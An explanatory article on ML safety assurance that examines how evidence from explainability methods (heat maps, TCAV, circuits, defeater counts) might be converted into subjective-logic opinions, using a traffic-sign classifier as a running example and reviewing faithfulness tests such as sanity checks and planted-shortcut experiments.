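# Turning qualitative evidence from explainability methods into quantitative uncertainty for machine-learning safety

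## What does a safety argument for a machine-learning model ask of its evidence?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules that a programmer wrote, so nobody can check it line by line against a specification. Engineers who want to put such a model into a car or a medical device still have to show that it is safe enough. They do this with an assurance argument, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets stated safety claims in a stated setting. The aerospace, rail, defence and nuclear industries all use safety cases (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). For a machine-learning model, the evidence includes measurements, such as an error rate on test images, and findings from explainability methods, which are techniques for investigating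 how the model reaches its outputs. Statisticians have long known how to turn an error rate into a probability with error bounds, but there is no routine way to do this for most explanations.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, give the example of a "highway pilot" that drives a car on the motorway and has to hand control back to the driver at a construction site. It detects the site from roadside signs, so a missed construction sign is a hazard. They trained a neural network on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs of 43 kinds of sign, and tested it on 12,629 images, 480 of which showed construction signs. The network missed 10 of these 480, or about 2.1%.

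### Claims, evidence and assumptions

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 112 studies, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts relevant to the claim. "The classifier misses at most 5% of the construction signs it encounters on the motorway" is a better claim than "The classifier is safe", because it sets a limit that evidence can show is met or exceeded. (The 5% is an invented target.) A test result is evidence for the claim. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proving it.

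Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of labelled boxes and arrows. A claim appears as a "goal" and a piece of evidence as a "solution". Assumptions and context hang off to the side. Larger arguments also contain "strategies", which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and "justifications" for choosing them. Three nodes are enough for the traffic-sign example:

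```
G1 (goal)                                  A1 (assumption)
The classifier misses at most 5%  -------> The test images represent
of the construction signs it      in       the signs that the car
encounters on the motorway.       context  encounters in operation.
        |                         of
        | supported by
        v
Sn1 (solution)
Test report: 470 of 480
construction signs found.
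```

Sn1 looks strong. Herd and Burton calculate a 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1% for the share of signs found, so even the lower end meets the 5% target. But the interval only accounts for chance variation in sampling images like those in the test set. If A1 is false, the interval describes the wrong population, however carefully the 470 were counted.

In a real project, the target comes from an analysis of the whole vehicle. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues start from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then account for how many signs the car meets, how many video frames it gets of each one, and its braking distance. They conclude that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They also limit false detections to 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres. Because these requirements are numerical, only numerical evidence can directly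 show that the detector meets them.

### The failure rate on test data and the failure rate on the road

Herd and Burton state the gap that an assurance argument has to cover as an approximate equality:

```
 #{ j : A(j) and P(j, M(j)) }       Σ p(i) over i with A(i) and G(i, M(i))
------------------------------  ≈  ----------------------------------------
        #{ j : A(j) }                      Σ p(i) over i with A(i)
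```

M is the model. A(i) means that the input i satisfies the assumptions about the operating conditions, and p(i) is the probability of meeting that input in operation. G is the guarantee required for safety, for instance that the car avoids a hazardous action. P is a property that a tester can measure, such as a correct label. The left side covers the test samples j, and the right side covers everything the car could encounter. Both fractions are success rates, and subtracting each from 1 gives the estimated and actual failure rates. In the example, the left side is 470/480 and the right side is unknown.

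The miss rate on the test set can differ from the rate on the road for several reasons. One is that the test set is finite, which the interval above accounts for. Another is that each test image counts equally, whereas some conditions are far more common than others on the road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8 of the 10 misses came from 40 night-time images and the other 2 from 440 daytime images. The miss rate would be 20% at night and under 0.5% by day. If the car encounters half of its construction signs at night, the actual miss rate is about 10%, nearly five times the estimate, even though the test report is correct.

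Swapping G for P also matters, because a wrong label on one image isn't the same as a car driving into roadworks. The car gets many frames of each sign, so it may recover from one bad frame, in which case the estimate would be too pessimistic. But if the same glare spoils every frame, the extra frames help little.

Assurance confidence is how strongly the argument and its evidence justify belief in a claim, and for Herd and Burton it concerns exactly this difference between the estimated and the actual rate. They trace the uncertainty to three layers:

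- **The model.** It may respond erratically to small changes in the image, or attach poorly calibrated probabilities to its outputs, so that "99% sure" does not mean right 99 times in 100.
- **The data.** Labels may be wrong and conditions may be missing. In the worked example of Paterson and colleagues, the images came from Germany while the car was meant for British roads, and there were too few pictures of heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones.
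- **The specification of the environment and the task.** Somebody has to write down what the car can encounter. The sample specification in Herd and Burton covers time of day, fog, road surface, sky, rain, reflections and shadows. Paterson and colleagues also list signs that are damaged or partly hidden. A team working from the shorter list could achieve full coverage of it and never test a sign behind a branch.

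Each layer in this list depends on the one below it. A statement about the model is only as reliable as the test data, and we can judge the data only as well as we have described the world it should represent.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a companion paper on the same problem, calls the difference between the two rates the "assurance gap". It concludes that closing the gap takes both statistical evidence and qualitative arguments, for example about whether an assumption is appropriate. A1 is one such assumption.

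### What an explanation could add

A test shows how often the classifier gets construction signs right, but not what it relies on to do so. A network that has learned to respond to the orange cones that usually stand near a construction sign would score well on photographs with cones and fail at sites without them. Evidence that the network relies on the sign itself would make A1 easier to defend, because small differences between the test images and the road would then matter less.

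Input heat maps, also called saliency maps, are the most familiar candidate for this evidence. They colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A map that highlights the sign but not the cones might support the claim that the classifier uses the relevant part of the scene.

Concept-based methods estimate how much the output depends on ideas that people have names for, such as "red triangular border" or "digging figure". They might support a claim that the classifier recognises construction signs by their defining features, and so should cope with a faded or tilted sign.

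Other methods examine the network's internals. A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to detect a piece of information, such as whether an image is foggy, from the network's internal activity. It could support the claim that the network represents conditions that call for caution. A circuit is a group of internal components that together carry out some step of the computation. Identifying one could support the stronger claim that a particular mechanism, rather than a known dangerous shortcut, produces the output.

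The reasoning that language models write out before answering is another source of evidence. If a language model plans a vehicle's manoeuvres, for example, any reasoning it writes out could support a claim that it chose a manoeuvre on permitted grounds, or that it did not intend to get around a restriction.

All of this depends on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. A tidy but unfaithful heat map is worse than none because it raises confidence without justification.

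Explanations like these are still rare in published safety arguments. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that 6 explicitly use what they call mechanistic evidence, which includes attribution (including heat maps), feature tracing and subsystem verification. They infer that 4 more use it. Roughly 40 studies explicitly use evidence from tests and similar evaluations.

### What the automotive standards require

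ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", is one of the two documents that matter most for a system like the highway pilot. It deals with hazards that arise when the system works as built but some condition on the road exposes a weakness in it. The standard calls for acceptance criteria for each safety goal, which can be quantitative, such as an acceptable accident rate. It also aims to turn unknown triggering conditions into known ones that engineers can make safe. An explanation of why the network missed ten signs could help engineers find those conditions.

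ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. Its introduction says that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for it to set detailed requirements on the process or the product. The document concentrates instead on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. It includes a clause of about a page titled "The role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments".

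In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi et al. (2026) extracted explainability demands from four safety publications, including these two. They report that Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 makes explainability a safety-related property of an AI system. Annex D is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The August 2024 draft from ISO also lists "Attention or saliency maps" and "Interpretable latent features" in another informative annex, under training safety measures, next to routine steps such as tuning the settings of the training process. A developer may therefore use heat maps while building a model, but the listing doesn't settle how much a good heat map should count once the model is finished. Priyadershi et al. also observe that safety standards describe desired outcomes without prescribing methods.

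ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. Level 3 cars drive themselves under certain conditions and then call on the driver to take over, which broadly fits the highway pilot.

Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows where explanations could fit. It takes a traffic-sign detector through the standard's main stages. Verification has to provide evidence that the system conforms to its safety requirements, and also confidence in "the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Reliance on orange cones would clearly be an unintended property. The verification evidence that Hawkins describes comes from tests and formal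 verification, including a check of how much haze the detector tolerates before its accuracy drops below the required level. This is good evidence about haze, but it would not reveal reliance on cones unless somebody had thought to test for it.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Suppose an engineer looks at the heat maps for twenty test images, finds the sign highlighted in all of them, and says she is 90% sure that the network relies on the sign. Her 90% expresses her own confidence, so it is a different kind of number from the 98% in the test report.

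The 98% is a frequency, the share of successes in a run of comparable trials, and anyone can repeat the count. The engineer's 90% is a degree of belief, a measure of how sure she is that the network relies on the sign. She did not examine ten similar networks and find that nine relied on it, so another engineer could look at the same maps and say 60% without miscounting anything. The two kinds of number are easy to confuse because they can be combined, as when somebody is 95% sure that a miss rate is below 5%.

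Herd and Burton describe a method by Goodenough and colleagues that lists the defeaters of a claim and counts how many the engineers have eliminated. Defeaters are stated doubts that would weaken or overturn the claim if they held. If the engineers have eliminated three of five defeaters, the confidence is 3/5. This ratio is neither a frequency nor a 60% probability that the claim is true, and Herd and Burton warn that it can't be combined with measured quantities.

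*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* borrows a four-level scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. Level 1 is randomness in the world, which a variance can express. Level 2 is uncertainty in beliefs based on the evidence, which confidence intervals can express. Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete enough to support the judgement. At level 4, nobody can assume they know the underlying structure, and qualitative judgement replaces reliable quantitative statements. The result of 470 out of 480 belongs to levels 1 and 2. Whether the test images were the right ones to use is a level 3 question, and whether anyone understands what makes the network fail is a level 4 question. Explanations bear mainly on levels 3 and 4, so they would be most useful where uncertainty is hardest to quantify.

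In 2024, Herd and Burton converted three measurements (the share of signs found, the calibration of the model and the coverage of the dataset) into "opinions" in subjective logic, a calculus for combining beliefs that keeps uncertainty as a separate quantity. They left out qualitative evidence. They write that many important types of evidence, such as explainability, are "purely qualitative in nature", and that subjective logic can in principle include qualitative insights, but how to do so needs further investigation. An engineer following their method could enter her 470 hits and 10 misses into the calculation, but had no agreed rule for entering the heat maps.

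## Why does a test result give a ratio when most explanations do not?

Entering the 470 hits and 10 misses takes three divisions. In subjective logic, an opinion on a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to 1, together with a base rate, the probability that somebody gives the claim before counting any evidence. Herd and Burton calculate the first three from the number of successes, r, and the number of failures, s:

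```
belief        b = r / (r + s + W)
disbelief     d = s / (r + s + W)
uncertainty   u = W / (r + s + W)
```

W is the prior weight, a constant that sets how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates. It is usually 2, which at a base rate of 0.5 amounts to starting the count with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With no evidence, u is 1. For the construction signs, the divisor is 482 and the opinion is (0.975, 0.021, 0.004). *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies the same calculation to a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008). That test had about five times as much data, so the uncertainty is about a fifth as large.

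Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve over all the success rates p that the network could have. The curve is highest where the evidence makes the rate most plausible:

```
density of p = p^(α−1) · (1−p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)
α = r + aW       β = s + (1−a)W
```

Here a is the base rate, and B(α, β) is a constant that makes the area under the curve equal 1. With a = 0.5 and W = 2, α is 471 and β is 11. The mean is 471/482, or 0.977, and 95% of the area lies between about 0.962 and 0.989. Herd and Burton give the 95% interval as 0.956 to 0.991, but those bounds enclose about 99% of the area. Both lower bounds are above the invented target of 95% of signs found. If the network had found 47 signs out of 48, which is the same rate, the 95% interval would have been 0.89 to 0.995, with its lower bound below the target.

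The belief of 0.975 refers to the proposition that the network will find the next construction sign. For the separate claim that the network misses at most 5% of construction signs, the relevant number is the area under the curve above 0.95, which is about 99.9%.

### What the count takes for granted

The 99.9% figure holds only if there is a defined trial and an agreed test of success, and if the trials are comparable, independent and sampled from a population. The traffic-sign test does well on the first two conditions. A trial is one image of a construction sign, and the network succeeds if its label matches the human one, so anyone who repeats the count will get 470.

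Defining success sometimes takes more thought. Herd and Heinemann count a video frame from their simulated drives as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance, so a frame with two of five such cones missed is a success. Another team might choose a stricter threshold and get different counts, but both teams could state their rule in advance and apply it without argument.

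The population is more of a problem. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) built the benchmark from about ten hours of video filmed on German roads in daytime in March, October and November 2010, so it contains no night-time images. They also discarded every sign with fewer than 30 images. Their camera took 25 frames per second, so a sign had to stay in view for more than a second to be included. That rule may well have removed some of the signs that a car passes at speed, which are the ones a highway pilot has least time to read.

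The independence assumption is a bigger problem. Stallkamp and colleagues took 30 images of each physical sign they kept, spaced evenly along the car's approach, so the 480 test images show only 16 construction signs. If a sign is faded or in deep shade, many of its 30 images are likely to fail together. The totals don't show how the ten misses are spread, but suppose they all came from one sign and we count that sign as missed. Then r is 15, s is 1, and the opinion becomes (0.83, 0.06, 0.11), with a 95% interval from about 0.71 to 0.985. The probability that the network meets the 95% target drops from 99.9% to about 21%. If the network had recognised all 16 signs, the probability would still be only 58%.

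Counting each sign as one trial probably understates the evidence, because 30 views of a sign carry more information than one. The right number of trials is somewhere between 16 and 480, but the formulas can't determine it because they use whatever r and s the engineer enters. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, acknowledge a related problem, that engineers often treat several metrics as independent evidence although all of them come from the same dataset or model.

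Still, more data could fix these faults. A team could film 500 different construction signs, by day and night, and count again. With an explanation, it is often unclear what to count.

### One heat map

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses very well in the test photographs of *PASCAL VOC 2007*, a standard image collection. Heat maps showed that the classifier was using a source tag, a line of text that appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unrelated signals.

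Anyone assessing the classifier would want to know about this discovery, but it is unclear what r and s would be. If the claim is "this classifier relies on the source tag", there is only one classifier, and it either relies on the tag or it doesn't. We could instead treat each photograph as a trial, but then somebody has to decide how much of the colour must fall on the tag for a map to count as a success, and there is no agreed threshold. The trials also share a classifier and a heat-map method. If the method tends to exaggerate sharp edges such as lettering, it will do so in every map, however many we produce.

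The engineer whose twenty heat maps all highlighted the construction sign could enter r = 20 and s = 0, which gives the opinion (0.91, 0, 0.09), close to the 90% confidence she expressed. This opinion is about whether the next heat map will highlight the sign. It applies to what the network relies on only if the maps are faithful, and the twenty maps provide no evidence that they are.

She might skip the counting and write down her opinion directly, say (0.90, 0, 0.10). But the formulas also work in reverse, turning an opinion into counts. *Quantifying Calibration Error in Neural Networks through Evidence-Based Theory* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2024) gives the reversed formulas as r = bW/u for successes and s = dW/u for failures. Her opinion is therefore equivalent to 18 successes and no failures, and any later calculation will treat it that way, although she never ran 18 trials.

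### One circuit

Evidence about circuits comes closer to being countable, because researchers can change a circuit and observe the effect. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) identifies circuits in vision transformers, a common kind of image network. Typographic attacks use misleading text in a picture to fool the network, and steering these circuits cut the attacks' success rate by more than 90%. Each attack either works or fails, so that figure comes from ordinary trials. It is good evidence that the circuits are involved in the attacks.

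An assurance argument would ideally go further and claim that the circuit is the mechanism by which the network recognises, say, a construction sign, but there is no agreed test for that claim. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, accepts that interventions can validate a hypothesis about a circuit, but reports no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a circuit that explains most of the behaviour is a success.

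The sampled population is also hard to define. Researchers find a circuit by scoring each component's importance over a sample of inputs and keeping the components that pass a threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that the result therefore depends on the whole procedure as well as the model, and that researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates with it. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), swapping the example images for equivalent ones of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit. *Seeing Through Circuits* suggests that the search yields a distribution over plausible circuits rather than one true circuit.

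A team could repeat the search 100 times on fresh samples and report that a certain connection turned up in 90 of them. This would be ratio evidence about the stability of the search, but it wouldn't show that the connection is correct, because a search with a built-in bias can return the same wrong connection every time.

### Mechanisms, and searches that find nothing

Even if all these problems were solved and everybody agreed that the sign classifier relies on orange cones, we still wouldn't know its miss rate. That depends on what share of construction sites have no cones and how often the network fails at them. If 1% of sites lack cones, the shortcut can add at most one percentage point to the miss rate; if 20% do, it can add up to 20. The heat map is evidence about the mechanism, so it doesn't show the share of sites without cones or the failure rate at those sites.

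A finding such as "we looked and saw nothing suspicious" is harder still to convert. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, caution that clean heat maps on single images do not show that a model avoids shortcuts, since not every image contains the misleading feature. In the horse classifier example, four-fifths of the horse pictures had no source tag, so five pictures chosen at random would all lack it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). A reviewer would then find nothing, even with perfect heat maps read correctly. Checking twenty pictures would reduce that risk to about 1%. But if the tag appeared on only one picture in a hundred, even twenty would all lack it 82% of the time.

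Examining many more heat maps helps only up to a point. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, a tool that groups large numbers of heat maps to reveal the different strategies a model uses, and found that it struggled with complex features and very rare groups of images. Finding no shortcut could therefore mean that there is none, or that the search was too weak to find it. To tell these apart, researchers need the method's detection rate, which they can measure by planting shortcuts and counting how many it finds.

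### Numbers that resemble ratios

Some evidence already comes as a number between 0 and 1, and it is tempting to feed it straight into the formulas. Herd and Burton do this with the Brier score, their measure of the network's calibration:

```
Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (f(i) − o(i))²
```

For each image i, f is the probability that the network gives to "construction sign", and o is 1 if the image shows one and 0 otherwise. If the network gives a real construction sign a probability of 90%, the image adds 0.01 to the sum, and if it gives 10%, the image adds 0.81. Herd and Burton report a sum of 2.148 over the 480 signs, so the score is about 0.004. They then use 2.148 in place of the number of failures.

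However, 2.148 is a sum of squared errors, not a count of failed signs. A hundred signs at 90% add as much to it as a single sign at 0%, though the single sign should worry a safety engineer far more. The Beta distribution describes yes-or-no outcomes, so its width is not the right error margin for an average of squared errors. It will usually be too wide, which errs on the safe side. The number of trials is also unclear. Herd and Burton's printed calibration opinion has an uncertainty of 0.0002, but their formula gives 2/482, or 0.004, for the 480 construction signs. The smaller figure is about what the formula gives for all 12,629 test images, most of which show other signs.

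Ouattara and colleagues turn calibration into counts another way. They sort predictions into bins by stated probability, take the number of correct predictions in each bin as r, and take the gap between that number and the expected number as s. Consider two perfectly calibrated bins of 100 predictions each, one at 95% and one at 5%. In both bins s is 0, but r is 95 in the first and 5 in the second, so the uncertainty is 2/97, or 0.02, in the first and 2/7, or 0.29, in the second. The 5% bin is therefore rated about fourteen times as uncertain as the 95% bin, even though the two are equally well calibrated and have the same amount of data.

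Dataset coverage has the opposite problem, because it is a count but involves no sampling. Herd and Burton list the road conditions that the data should include and check which combinations appear. Their example specification allows 167 pairs of conditions, such as night with a wet road. If a dataset contained 150 of these (an invented figure), belief would be 150/169, or 0.89, and uncertainty 2/169, or 0.012. But the team has checked all 167 pairs, not a random sample from a larger set, so it knows the coverage exactly.

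The uncertainty then depends on how conditions are listed and counted. The same specification has 756 combinations of three conditions, so a team that counts triples gets an uncertainty of 2/758, or 0.003, without collecting another image. Yet a condition missing from the list does not raise the uncertainty. Herd and Burton partly recognize this problem. They call it debatable whether W belongs in the coverage formula, and would allow leaving it out where there is reasonable certainty about the list.

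That leaves scores for explanations themselves. *Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF* (Hacker and Seewig, 2023) describes an error-detection method that produces scores from 0 to 1 for several weaknesses of a network, including poor interpretability. Herd and Burton mention this method and suggest that such scores can become opinions "in a similar way". However, a score is of little use as a probability unless it is clear what it is the probability of.

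If 80% of a heat map's colour falls inside the outline of the sign, the map scores 0.8. For that score to be a probability, about 80% of many cases with the same score would need to have a particular outcome, but nobody has specified that outcome or checked how often it occurs. Squaring the score would keep it between 0 and 1 and rank every map in the same order, but it would change 0.8 to 0.64, and we have no reason to prefer either version. The score also has no sample size, so we can't calculate its uncertainty, which would be 0.17 for 8 successes out of 10 but 0.002 for 800 out of 1,000.

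The same is true of the share of "variance explained", a measure that *High-Dimensional Statistics* proposes for circuits. A circuit that explained 90% of the variation in a network's output would not have a 90% chance of being the true mechanism, and it would not necessarily account for the network's behaviour on 90% of images.

Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of AI Training Dataset using Subjective Logic*, state the requirement plainly: where evidence is not directly countable, somebody has to devise a scheme for interpreting it. Their example is a rating from 1 to 5. Imagine that a reviewer rates twenty heat maps this way, giving twelve of them a 4 or 5, six a 3, and two a 1 or 2. The opinion depends heavily on what a 3 means:

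| How the six 3s count | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| As support | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| As opposition | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| As uncertainty | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The last row uses a variant of the same paper's formulas in which the weight of the uncertain evidence, here 6, replaces W. Another variant suits cases where something other than the number of observations determines the uncertainty. Someone has to choose the uncertainty in advance, and the formulas then divide the rest between belief and disbelief.

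### Three doubts out of five

The defeater score has the form of a ratio too. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, illustrate it with the keypad of a medical device and the claim that its markings are unambiguous. A design review found no ambiguities, and the logs showed no user errors. They list six reasons why this might not be enough:

- The review may have covered an old design.
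- The review process may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few user trials.
- The users may have been atypical.
- The conditions of use may have been atypical.

In the example, the developers have eliminated the first four. Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6, which they read as "4 out of 6", not as a fraction.

One reason not to treat this score as a probability is that it depends on how finely the team divides the doubts. If a team has eliminated three of five doubts and then splits one of the three into three smaller ones, its score rises from 3|5 to 5|7, or from 60% to 71% if read as percentages, with no new evidence. The doubts also differ in importance. If one of the two remaining doubts is that the heat maps are unfaithful, the others hardly matter.

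Putting 3|5 into the opinion formulas doesn't help. Setting r = 3 and s = 2 gives the opinion (0.43, 0.29, 0.29), but this treats the two open doubts as observed failures, when they are only doubts that nobody has ruled out yet.

Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, traces the notation to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it as a rank. Cohen ordered the circumstances that might falsify a hypothesis by importance, and each test in his series included all the earlier ones. A hypothesis at 3|5 had therefore survived everything that one at 2|5 had, and more, but the notation did not show how much better supported it was. Ranks from different series could not be compared either, except when a hypothesis had passed none of the tests or all of them.

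Counting eliminated defeaters abandons Cohen's ordering, so two arguments can both score 3|5 after ruling out different doubts. Graydon recommends giving the newer measure another name and warning its users that its validity still needs careful study. Goodenough and colleagues themselves find the total "not so interesting". They care mainly about the doubts that remain, because developers can decide whether each one deserves more work.

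## Can explanation methods be tested so that successes and failures can be counted?

The engineer has only one sign classifier, but she can test her heat-map method on forty other networks. If she trains them herself and plants a flaw in half, she knows which ones are flawed and can count how often the method is right. She can then use that record to decide how much the method's next finding should change her mind.

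She needs two rates: the hit rate, which is how often the method flags networks that have the flaw, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags networks that don't. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is how many times more probable a flag is if the network has the flaw than if it doesn't. Even if a method flags 90% of flawed networks, she learns nothing from a flag if it also flags 90% of clean ones, because the ratio is then 1. Few commonly used tests measure both rates.

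### Removing the important pixels

The best-known test of a heat map is to remove the pixels that it marks as important and see how much the output changes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the usual definitions, which amount to this:

```
deletion(k)  = f(image with its k most important pixels replaced)
insertion(k) = f(blank image with its k most important pixels restored)
```

Here f is the network's output for the class, such as the probability of "construction sign". The tester increases k step by step and measures the area under each curve. If the map highlights the pixels that matter, the probability drops early under deletion and rises early under insertion, so a good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. The test is still in common use. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores methods on 1,000 images by subtracting the deletion area from the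 insertion area.

An area is an average of outputs, so it doesn't provide the counts r and s. To get counts, the engineer could blank out the tenth of the pixels that the map ranks highest in each image, separately blank out a random tenth, and record a success whenever the first lowers the output more. But that would only show that the maps are better than chance at finding influential pixels.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Grey patches, blur and noise all produce images unlike those the network was trained on, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice strongly affects how methods rank. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) compares the rankings from four removal tests and finds that they usually disagree. It also reports that Fake-CAM, an obviously wrong heat map, outscored leading methods on existing metrics. *Local Additive Feature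 Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the tests measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines criteria that can reverse each other's rankings. Two of them are sufficiency, which is how well the output is preserved when only the marked features remain, and comprehensiveness, which is how far the output falls when the marked features are removed. For example, a classifier might be able to recognise a construction sign from either its red border or its digging figure. A heat map that marks only the border would score very well on sufficiency, because the border alone is enough, but very badly on comprehensiveness, because the classifier can still use the figure when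 the border is removed.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP, a popular way of dividing the credit for an output among features, against measured causal effects, and finds that it does much better when a signal is inserted than when one is deleted. SHAP picked out the features behind an inserted sentiment signal with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers deleted sentiment instead, it scored 0.52 and 0.51, although a separate readout registered the deletion correctly in 77% of pairs. If this holds more widely, it weakens safety arguments, which mostly need evidence that something is absent.

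### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing what the correct map looks like. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and checked whether the heat maps changed. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is the pair (w₁, w₂), so new weights produce a new explanation. In a second test, they trained networks on random labels, which left nothing meaningful to learn.

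Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). Many of the others produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that performed no better than chance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative signals. Its maps looked much the same even after the researchers randomised the whole network.

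If a method produces the same map for a trained network and a random one, it would presumably produce that map whether or not the network relied on the sign. In an assurance argument, the map then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if it looks convincing.

Passing a sanity check proves much less than failing one, because a map can change with the model's weights and still be wrong. The result may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the checks on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation also passed. The paper objects to the choice of tasks but accepts that a map which ignores the model is useless for debugging it.

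### Concept scores

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, looks more promising because its score really is a count. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim and colleagues start with example images of a concept, such as "red triangular border", and a set of random images. They train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets using the network's internal activity, which yields a direction that stands for the concept. Then they take every image of the class and check whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for the class:

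```
TCAV score = images whose output would rise / all images of the class
```

If the output would rise for 432 of 480 construction signs (an invented result), the score is 0.9. Entering r = 432 and s = 48 has two problems. First, each image counts only as a yes or a no, so an image on which the concept has a negligible effect counts as much as one on which it determines the answer. Second, the count treats the direction as fixed, but a different set of random images produces a different direction and a different score.

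Because even a meaningless concept yields a score, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random sets and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5, the neutral value. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that this t-test had a false-positive rate of 100% on the concepts it considered, because it underestimates how much scores from noise vary. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels "concept" and "random" 500 times to estimate that variation, had a false-positive rate of 0% on the same concepts. How much evidence a "statistically significant" result provides for a concept therefore depends on the test used.

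*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that a larger sample may not reduce the variance of the TCAV score, even though the variance of the underlying sensitivities shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This happens when the concept has no effect on some images, because a tiny change in the concept vector's direction then flips their votes. *α-TCAV* (2026) replaces the votes with smooth scores to reduce this instability. The smooth version is probably the better measure, but it is no longer a count of successes.

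### Circuits that change with the sample

Circuits raise the same issue of stability. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tests it with the bootstrap, a standard way of measuring sampling error. The researchers drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each. They worked with three small language models and three tasks, such as naming a year later than the one in the prompt, and compared circuits by their Jaccard index:

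```
J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit
```

Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60 of them have an index of 60/140, or 0.43. The study found high instability under nearly every change tested, including new samples, reworded prompts and different settings. Some of the instability comes from approximations in the calculation, but even the exact effect of a single connection varied a lot between inputs.

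*Certified Circuits* partly solves this by guaranteeing that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the example set. But several incompatible circuits can satisfy the usual criteria equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. For example, two searches could find circuits that both reproduce the network's answers, even though only one responds to orange cones. An engineer who wants hit and false-alarm rates for a circuit method should repeat the search on each test network, because a single search could find either circuit.

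### Planted shortcuts in image classifiers

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the kind of experiment that can supply both rates. In one task, a network estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They pasted a hospital tag onto all the training images of children who had not reached puberty, and the network learned to use it. In other versions, they used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag.

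A network counted as flawed if adding the signal to a new image switched its answer to the matching class more than 85% of the time, and as clean if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal. This test confirms the flaw without using any explanation.

The heat maps highlighted the tag in both flawed and clean networks. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that coloured only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For plain gradient maps in the X-ray task, the average similarity was 0.65 for flawed networks and 0.56 for clean ones. In a dog-breed task it was 0.71 for flawed networks and 0.76 for clean ones, so the maps highlighted the tag slightly more when the network was not using it. These similarity scores do not give a likelihood ratio directly, but any threshold on scores this close would probably produce a ratio near 1.

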